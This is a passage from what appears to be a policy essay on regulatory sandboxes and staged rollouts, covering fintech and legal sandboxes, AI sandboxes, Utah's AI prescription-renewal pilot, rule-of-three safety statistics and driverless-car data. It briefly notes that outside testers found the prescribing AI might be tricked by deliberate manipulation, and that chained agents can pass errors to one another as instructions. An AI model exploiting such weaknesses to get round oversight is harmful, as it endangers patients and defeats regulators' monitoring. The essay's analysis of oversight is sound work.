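*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) is the first evaluation of whether a sandbox helps financial technology firms raise money. The FCA admitted firms in successive cohorts, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with those that had not, and separate the effect of entry from industry-wide changes such as a good year. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

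The FCA did not choose firms by lottery, and firms chose when to apply. A company about to expand may apply to the sandbox and approach investors in the same few months, so even with staggered entry, a rise in funding may reflect the company's plans rather than the sandbox.

The pattern of the gains fits the idea that the sandbox attracted investors by making firms easier for strangers to assess and cheaper to bring through regulation. In the working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), the gain was largest for smaller and younger firms, about which investors know least. More of the money came from first-time investors and from abroad. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance from the FCA.

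Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate two explanations for the success of sandbox firms. The FCA might select better firms (screening), or taking part might make firms better (momentum). They paired each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same industry and year, and estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is:

outcome = a + b × EverAdmitted + c × AfterEntry + controls

"EverAdmitted" is 1 for a sandbox firm in every period, including those before it entered. "AfterEntry" becomes 1 only once the firm has entered. The coefficient b therefore measures how sandbox firms differ from other firms, and c measures how they change after entry.

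There was some evidence of screening. Sandbox firms averaged about 22 employees, against 11 for their matches, and raised money in 17% of quarters, against 13%. But the coefficient c was never statistically significant for size or fundraising.

This does not quite refute Cornelli and colleagues. Only 38 of the 111 firms that entered between 2016 and 2019 had the data and the match needed for the fundraising comparison. A firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter fell by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of more than five. Sandbox firms had been raising money in about 20% of quarters before they entered, so a five-point rise would be substantial, and the study could have missed it. Hellmann and colleagues also point out that the two teams used different statistical models. The evidence for screening seems reasonably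 good, but the evidence on momentum is unsettled.

Hellmann and colleagues also found a spillover, an effect on people or firms outside the trial. Two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and more of them raised capital after a year. One possible reason is that later firms can copy what the regulator has accepted. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and a new platform can now expect the same treatment. Hellmann and colleagues welcome the extra competition, with some reason, but a concession can spread this way before anyone knows whether it harms customers.

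Neither team measured harm to customers. A lender that profited by misleading customers might raise more capital, hire more staff and survive longer, so it would count as a success in both studies.

### Utah counted complaints

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. Most US states allow only lawyers to own law firms or give legal advice. Utah's court waives one or both rules for approved providers. Depending on the waiver, a company with outside investors can employ lawyers, or trained non-lawyers and software can help clients directly.

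Utah's legal sandbox supervises providers more closely when lawyers are less involved. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) describes three levels. Providers report every three months if lawyers do the legal work, and monthly if non-lawyers or software do it under a lawyer's oversight. Providers with little or no lawyer involvement also report monthly, and must pass an assessment before launch and an audit after their first 20 to 30 cases. For each service, providers report what the client wanted and received, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint.

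The regulators also defined harm in advance: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a client who fails to use their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or a client who buys something unnecessary or inappropriate. Since they know how many services the providers have delivered, they can calculate a rate of harm, which was not possible in the two FCA studies.

By January 2024 providers had delivered 76,216 services, and the office running the sandbox had received 14 complaints. Nine involved one of the defined harms, a rate of one per 8,468 services. An early count found one harm-related complaint per 1,500 services, according to IAALS, the research institute at the University of Denver where Cornett and Bednarz work. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) reported fewer than one complaint per 4,800 services by September 2022.

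This is weak evidence of steady improvement, because the early rate rested on only two harm-related complaints and the mix of services shifted from wills and family matters towards military and immigration work. Cornett and colleagues also note that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so the latest rate of one in 8,468 could be better or worse than what clients get elsewhere.

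Complaints are also a poor way to detect bad legal advice, because clients won't complain about losing a right they didn't know they had. In 15 of the first 18 months with data, the most common service was end-of-life planning, which includes wills. A badly drafted will usually causes trouble only after the client has died, and the sandbox may have closed by then.

Audits can find errors that clients miss, but Utah conducted only three in the period, and they found no material or substantial harm. An audit normally covers 20 case files, which the provider itself gathers, so the three together would have examined about 60 of the 76,216 services.

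Utah's sandbox never tested its riskiest category, services with little or no lawyer involvement. The court approved one provider in that category, but it withdrew without launching. Lawyers delivered about four-fifths of the sandbox's services. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that the sandbox had not attracted the kinds of technology regulators may have hoped for. Utah's low complaint rate therefore provides almost no evidence about software that gives legal advice by itself.

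The court has changed the terms several times. It originally set a two-year limit, then extended it to seven years in 2021, so the pilot ends in 2027. In March 2023 it began charging fees and requiring providers to show how they would reach underserved communities, which from September 2024 had to be in Utah. It also excluded for-profit immigration services. The number of participants fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 by April 2025. Arizona instead repealed its ban on non-lawyer ownership and licensed the new firms, whose number rose from 19 to 136 over the same period.

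According to Stanford Law School, one of several reasons Utah's regulators gave for the cuts was concern that firms in Arizona were concentrating on personal injury and mass claims. The concern may have been sensible, but it was not based on Utah's complaint figures, which had stayed low. Utah's example shows that a regulator can collect data on harm for years and then base its decision on something else.

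Providers have no route to a permanent licence. A provider that does well can get an annual licence with lighter reporting, but only until the pilot ends. Some applicants told Cornett and colleagues that this uncertainty made them reluctant to take part. The uncertainty also weakens the trial, because companies have less reason to build an ambitious service if they may lose permission to run it in 2027.

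IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. The institute has an interest in the result, since Utah based its sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published in 2019. Lucy Ricca, one of the Stanford researchers, was the first director of the Utah office. Both teams criticise the programme openly, but an evaluation by someone with no part in its design would be more convincing.

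### Riskwashing and capture

In *New Political Economy* in 2022, Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska criticised sandboxes as "riskwashing", meaning that a regulator's involvement makes a product seem less risky than it is. Some evidence supports this. Firms in the FCA sandbox told the consultancy Deloitte in interviews that acceptance gave them more credibility with investors and customers. In Utah, some of the sandbox's leaders worried that providers were using authorisation as a kind of endorsement from the court.

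Utah also renamed its provider categories from low, moderate and high "risk" to low, moderate and high "innovation", because the newer word sounds less negative. The definitions still depend on how much danger a service might pose to clients, so the change is a clear example of riskwashing, although the office seems to have meant well.

Firms may deserve some of the credibility they gain from a sandbox. If the FCA has screened a firm and watched it serve real customers without trouble, an investor has learned something about that firm. This is a better reply than the usual one, that regulators don't endorse anything. The FCA does tell applicants that it will not be able to endorse their business, and in 2024 Utah replaced its official badge on providers' websites with a notice inviting complaints or feedback. But the credibility extends to the whole firm, even though the test covered one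 product with a few customers. Publishing what each test examined, and what went wrong, would help to reduce this mismatch.

Critics warn of capture, meaning that a regulator who works closely with firms in a programme meant to promote innovation may come to share their interests. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, dismissed sandboxes in 2018: "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." Defenders answer that the products will reach the market anyway, and that a sandbox lets the regulator learn about them earlier and in more detail. The spillovers in Britain also count against the simplest form of capture, in which a regulator protects a few favoured firms, since such a regulator would be unlikely to attract new competitors for them. They don't rule out a regulator that has become too sympathetic to the industry as a whole.

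Established firms can gain influence too. In 2023 Utah's court handed administration of the sandbox to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body, which now oversees and funds the office. The court still makes the final decision on each provider. But the sandbox exists to test competitors to lawyers, some lawyers had resisted it, and it has shrunk considerably since. This does not prove that the Bar caused the decline, and the court had its own concerns, but the Bar is an odd choice to run the sandbox if the aim is to avoid capture.

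### Sandboxes for AI

In 2025 the FCA started AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try out AI systems on live business with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that tests AI. The FCA has said it will rely on its existing rules and avoid adding new ones for AI, so participants mainly get help applying the existing rules.

The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to the FCA (2026), the second has eight, including Barclays, Experian, GoCardless and UBS, and began testing in April 2026. Their projects include support for people choosing investments, explanations of credit scores, checks for money laundering, and agentic payments, in which an AI agent makes payments for a customer. Testing finishes at the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It has already shared some lessons with other firms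 in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from the tests.

Until the evaluation appears, the best guide to the difficulties is what firms and experts told the FCA beforehand. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Respondents warned that a model can behave very differently in use than it did during validation. Some doubted that firms could adequately evaluate the more capable models. Respondents also said it is difficult to decide when a model is ready, including whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether the system should match a human or do much better. A few pointed out that firms usually test a model alone but increasingly connect several in a chain of agents, where one system's mistake is passed to another as an instruction.

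Respondents also wanted the testing kept separate from the FCA's ordinary supervision. That would encourage firms to admit problems, because they would fear punishment less. But the staff who know most about a fault might not be the staff responsible for acting on it. Unless the two teams agree when they must share information, the separation could undo much of the benefit of having a regulator present.

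Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. Its small first group included a Philips system that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a Newton's Tree service that monitors AI in hospitals for deteriorating performance. Regulators judge a medical device by the purpose its maker states. This makes it fairly clear what to test, but it leaves out a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

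Spain created its AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the European Union's AI Act became law. It admitted 12 systems in the Act's "high-risk" category, which covers listed uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The work mostly concerned how companies could meet the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight, and the Spanish authorities used it to write guides for others. This helps companies that face a new law, but a system can meet every requirement in the Act and still have effects that nobody thought to regulate.

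Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the company and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period before the system goes on the market, which may include supervised testing in real conditions. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines but remains liable for damage to other people.

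At the end of a sandbox trial, the European authority writes an exit report, whereas in the FCA's original design the firm wrote its own final report. That should make the European report more trustworthy. But the public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree, so a company whose test went badly can keep the result from its own customers and its competitors' customers.

### Agents and general-purpose models

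The most valuable thing AI oversight can borrow from sandboxes is a regulator who sees the system in live use. In a staged deployment, the developer gathers nearly all the evidence and decides what it means, whereas in the FCA's AI Live Testing the regulator can observe several firms at once. If payment agents at two banks both pay the same fake invoice, each bank may treat it as an isolated error. The FCA could notice that both agents run on the same model, and that every other company using that model may have the same problem. Because copies of a model share their flaws, observing several firms is more useful for AI than it was for most financial products.

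A sandbox for AI agents should cap payments, messages or whatever else the agents do, as well as the number of customers. Suppose a bank admits 500 customers to a 30-day test of agentic payments. If each agent can spend £100 a day, the most the agents can spend during the test is £1.5 million. Without a spending limit, a faulty agent could empty the customers' accounts in an afternoon. The sandbox should also collect reports from outside the bank, because a shop that has to deal with hundreds of mistaken orders is not one of the bank's customers and won't appear in its complaint figures.

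Sandboxes have very few places. AI Live Testing had 15 across its two groups, and Scottish Widows took part in both. Giving each firm a case manager and technical help is expensive, and in Utah shortages of staff and money caused delays even with a few dozen providers. A sandbox this small can study a sample of AI uses closely, but it can't screen them all. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because careless firms, whose products most need watching, have little reason to volunteer, and the regulator favours applicants that are ready.

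General-purpose models are harder to fit into a sandbox, because an application describes a product, its users and what success would look like. A bank can do this for a payment agent, but the developer of a frontier model can't, because customers will find uses it never considered. Even a personal assistant may compare mortgages and then apply for one. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's view that some agents may need authorisation at launch, while others may evolve into products that fall under its rules. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest. An update could turn a product into one of these agents long after the regulator had assessed it for entry.

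The firm in the sandbox may not control the model either. Some respondents to the FCA complained that outside suppliers continuously update large models without users seeing the changes. A bank could therefore begin a test with one system and finish with another, which would make the results hard to interpret even if the test lasted only a few months. The regulator could require the bank to use a fixed version, or at least to report every change, but the bank can promise this only if its supplier agrees. Neither the FCA's rules for banks nor a waiver of them obliges the supplier to cooperate.

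For these reasons, sandboxes suit a particular service built on a general-purpose model much better than the model itself. Utah's separate pilot of an AI system that renews prescriptions tests a service of this kind. Regulators who want a similar view of a frontier model would probably do better to join the developer's own staged release, with a right to see its monitoring records and incident reports at each stage, than to ask for a list of uses. They could also define the trial by what the model is allowed to do, such as spend money, send messages or change files. The developer can list the tools it has given an agent even if it can't list everything people will ask the agent to do, and the regulator can require a new decision before the agent gets another tool.

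## Widening use step by step, and how much each step can reveal

The public contract for Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals describes each stage and sets a specific number of patients for the early ones. We can therefore work out how much each stage could show about safety, which is hard to do for most AI releases.

Doctronic, a health technology company, built the AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the details against Surescripts, a record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day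 supply if the answers fit its guidelines, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor.

### Three phases on paper

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains the terms. Despite the title, all the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026. Utah's licensing authority promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months, provided the company followed the safety plan attached as Schedule B.

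Schedule B has three phases. In phase one (the first 250 patients), a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two (the next 1,000 patients), the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to a doctor and an annual review of clinical outcomes.

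Under the signed agreement, the first 250 patients are a total across all drugs, and physicians review all of the next 1,000. Other accounts give different numbers. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals of each drug class, and then about 10% of prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts a 10% sample in phase two.

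The state has since changed the first of these terms. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original contract did not count prescriptions by group. The office lists no change to the full review in phase two.

The office must approve the move to the next phase even after the pilot reaches 250. Doctronic reports how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. In phase two it also reports how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human doctor, and in phase three it adds how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes.

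Schedule B gives no pass mark for any of these measures. But in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company's AI and its physicians to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Leaving the pass mark open lets officials consider things that a percentage doesn't capture, but it also lets them decide in hindsight, as Merton warned, that whatever result they got was good enough.

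Every month Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each kind physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints and any bad health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from the rules, but no particular result obliges anyone to stop the pilot. Utah has been stricter with its newer pilots, in which AI systems start treatment for a few conditions. In those pilots, a severe adverse event automatically returns the system to full review by physicians.

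### What the first five months showed

After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its AI and its physicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to trick it. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

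The state published fuller results in May 2026, covering the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then looked at those cases. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

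At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The initial reviewer would accept about 655 of them and question about 65, and neither physician would accept around 22 of those 65. In phase three, most of those 22 would go to the pharmacy without any physician looking at them. They might well do no harm, since a doctor can want a newer blood test without thinking the drug is wrong. About 87 other patients would see a doctor when they could have had the renewal at once.

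The 97% agreement rate is less informative than the 91% rate. Second physicians reviewed only the renewals that a colleague had questioned, so their reviews could raise the rate above 91% but not lower it. If they had also checked the renewals that their colleagues approved, and had questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of all renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) nevertheless quoted the 97% when it called the results "very reasonable".

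According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best any system could score. But even the 97% falls short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. Either Legion's pass mark is too strict for this kind of judgement, or Doctronic isn't ready for phase two. Doctronic has no pass mark of its own, so its result doesn't show which is true.

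All these figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, who work for a company that wants to move to the next phase, though the state has since started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask about it properly, the physician could agree with the AI and both would be wrong.

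Phase one measures agreement under full supervision, with a physician approving every prescription that reached a patient. The absence of serious incidents is therefore evidence about the AI and the physicians together, and reveals little about what would happen to patients if the AI acted alone.

### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the medicine still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

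The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the data with them, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

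This was a fair reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the objection to phase two, when the patient may collect the drug before the physician's check. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May offered a better defence by comparing the AI with how renewals happen in practice. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's records. Demanding full medical records from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a standard that several ordinary renewal routes don't meet. But the memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients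 have.

The office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not require it. It also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

Phase one is the latest phase that public accounts confirm. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in that phase seven months into the partnership. The original 12 months ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot does not renew automatically, and the office must decide whether to continue it. The FAQ does not report any group of drugs moving to phase two. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, although the FAQ now mentions up to two.

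### What 250 harmless renewals rule out

Suppose that the AI does reach phase two and that its first 250 unsupervised renewals harm nobody. How reassuring should that be?

Let *p* be the chance that one use causes harm. The chance that a use is harmless is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* uses in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing at least one harm is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

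To find out which rates a clean record makes implausible, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 250 harmless uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/250, or 1.2%, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 250 uses without harming anyone. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.2%.

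A 1.2% rate of harm is very high for drug renewals. A doctor whose renewals injured one patient in 100 would soon lose their licence, but would still have about an 8% chance of completing 250 renewals without an injury.

For each number of uses, the table shows which harm rates can be ruled out if no harm occurs, and how likely a harm of a given rate is to appear.

| Uses | Upper bound if none causes harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 harm |
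|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The 100 in the top row is the size of the first stage in Utah's acne pilot, which Nolla Health began in September 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the next stage covers 500 patients. The 1,250 is the total for Doctronic's first two phases under the original agreement. In 1,250 uses, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably show up at least once, but one that affects one in 100,000 almost certainly would not. It would take about 300,000 uses to have a good chance of seeing the rarer harm.

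Sampling makes this harder in phase three. If only a physician's review would reveal a certain kind of mistake, and physicians review 5% of renewals, Doctronic would have to issue six million renewals for physicians to review 300,000.

The rule also shows why Utah was right to count each group of drugs separately. Suppose that only five of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. Even if all five were harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 45%, calculated exactly because 3/*n* is too crude for such small numbers. The other 245 renewals, for drugs such as antihistamines and statins, would provide almost no evidence about the risk of renewing blood thinners.

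If one harm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. One injury among 250 patients would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%, and the pilot would need about 395 patients, with no further injury, to bring the bound back to 1.2%. It would be sensible to decide in advance whether one injury stops the pilot or lengthens the stage. Legion's pass mark needs similar care, because its AI could pass with four disagreements in 250 requests even if the true rate of disagreement were above 3.5%.

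Small first stages are still useful. A stage of 250 is good for finding common faults, such as a form that confuses patients or a drug that the system often misreads, and it exposes few people to them. But passing it justifies only a somewhat larger stage, not releasing the system to everyone.

Software can reach large numbers of people much faster than a prescription service in one state. On the service with ten million conversations a day from the earlier example, a canary release to 1% of traffic would cover 300,000 conversations in three days. That could be enough to reveal harms that appear immediately, but if a harm takes six months to appear, the number of conversations hardly matters until six months have passed.

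### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Makers of driverless cars have faced this problem for longer than makers of AI agents, and over far more uses. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

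Even then, the company would only have ruled out a worse rate. To measure the death rate of its cars to within 20%, it would have to drive them about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them.

Less serious events are more common, so evidence about them arrives much sooner. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Using this evidence is practical, but it assumes that a system which avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones. That is probably true in general, though it could be wrong for a car that handles everyday traffic very well but causes a fatal crash in a rare situation.

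California widens the use of driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry passengers for money also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own pilot and deployment stages. The DMV can suspend a permit if it finds the cars unsafe.

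In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, to charge for rides without a safety driver at all hours across San Francisco. By the end of October, Waymo's cars had driven about 7.1 million miles with no human at the wheel. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.08 deaths over that distance. A record with no deaths was therefore likely whether the cars were safe or fairly dangerous, so regulators had to rely on data about less serious crashes and on what they knew of the company's engineering.

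In April 2025, the DMV proposed adding a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles, about 30 times the reported crash rate Kalra and Paddock gave for human drivers. The minimum could still help identify a company whose cars are nowhere near ready, but meeting it can't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

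Waymo now has a much larger record. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but because such crashes are rare, the margin of error ran from 39% to 99% fewer. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

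Waymo's crash data are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo makes the comparison itself, but outsiders can check its crash counts because companies must report such crashes to federal regulators. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to get right, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and Waymo's routes differ from an average driver's.

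The evidence on deaths was still thin, because human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused only 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. The count also depends on which deaths are included. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. A count of all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo includes this one, although the Waymo was standing still. Anyone who uses the rule of three has to decide beforehand what counts as an event, to avoid the temptation to choose a definition that suits the results.

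### Low rates among hundreds of millions of people

Waymo's fleet grew over several years, but a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people while its makers are still learning about harms that affect one user in several thousand.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, though the groups may overlap.

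These figures show how many people could be seriously affected by a bad answer, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that, because they are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

A trial with 250 users would have only a 31% chance of including anyone with signs of suicidal intent in a given week. If the model gave a dangerous answer to one in every hundred such people, 1.5 users in every 100,000 would receive one each week. A trial would need about 200,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these cases in a week. Among 800 million users, 12,000 people would receive a dangerous answer every week.

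Developers can shorten this search if they know what to look for. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Finding that many among ordinary users would have taken a far larger trial. Utah could test Doctronic the same way, using actors or simulated patients who describe early signs of bleeding while asking for more blood thinners.

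But these tests can't replace a gradual release, because they only cover dangers somebody has already thought of. A test can measure with little effort how often the system fails in a dangerous situation, but a developer also needs to know how often people get into that situation, and learns this from real use.

### When the arithmetic is too generous

The rule of three assumes that each use is independent of the others, that the system stays the same, and that someone recognises harm when it occurs. All of these assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, which nearly always makes a clean record look better than it is.

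Uses are not independent when the same people return. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, and the danger depended mainly on the patient's health, the trial would provide little more information than 100 independent uses, and the upper bound would be about 3%, not 1.2%. The original threshold of 250 patients was better in this respect than the new one, which counts prescriptions.

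Failures can also cluster in particular situations. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents don't appear in the injury statistics, and millions of miles driven at night or during the summer holidays could not have revealed the problem. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, they could all make the same mistake on the same morning.

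The early users of a system may also differ from later ones. Doctronic's patients choose to take part, and Utah's office admits that it doesn't know how they differ from other patients. If healthier or more organised patients sign up first, 250 harmless renewals are weaker evidence that renewals will be safe for the people who come later.

Doctronic's system will also change. Schedule B provides for regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. After the five-month results, another founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious. That may well be good for patients, but the 91% came from a version that approved fewer requests, and the new approvals would come from cases that version escalated.

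Strictly speaking, the count should restart at zero after every such change, but no company that updates its software every month could work that way. A quicker option is to run the new version on the stored cases and have physicians review only those where its decision differs. If it changes 20 decisions out of 1,250, they could review them in an afternoon. Doctronic has promised to log every decision, so it should have the records to do this. The method would still miss patients whom the new version would have asked different questions.

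Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of a broader version of the problem, which TechTarget calls "scope creep". Once people have accepted an AI system, its seller may be able to change it a great deal without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

The assumption about recognising harm is probably the weakest. Suppose a patient's kidneys slowly get worse while the AI keeps renewing a drug that is no longer safe for them. The patient may notice nothing for months, and when they fall ill, their own doctor may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Doctronic only has to report the bad outcomes it learns about, and it has little chance of learning about this one.

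If people notice only a fraction *d* of the harms, the upper bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/(*d* × *n*)

If people notice only one harm in ten, 250 renewals with no noticed harm rule out only harm rates above 12%. Detecting a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses would then take three million uses instead of 300,000.

A pilot can therefore also reveal more without growing. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients on blood thinners should see a physician after about 90 days, with up-to-date laboratory results on file. The office meant this mainly as a safeguard, but it would also reveal harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service claiming that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", since a patient who thinks a claim is hopeless has less reason to report an injury.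 If regular follow-up raised the share of harms that people notice from 10% to 50%, phase two's 1,000 patients would provide as much evidence as 5,000 patients without follow-up.

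## Randomized pilots and A/B tests: comparing with what would have happened anyway

Suppose Utah follows 1,000 Doctronic patients for a year and finds that kidney function declined in 30 of them. Utah couldn't tell from that count whether the AI harmed anyone, because some of the 30 would have got worse even with a human doctor renewing their prescriptions. The state would need to know how many, but it can't observe the same patients both with and without the AI.

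### Why before-and-after figures mislead

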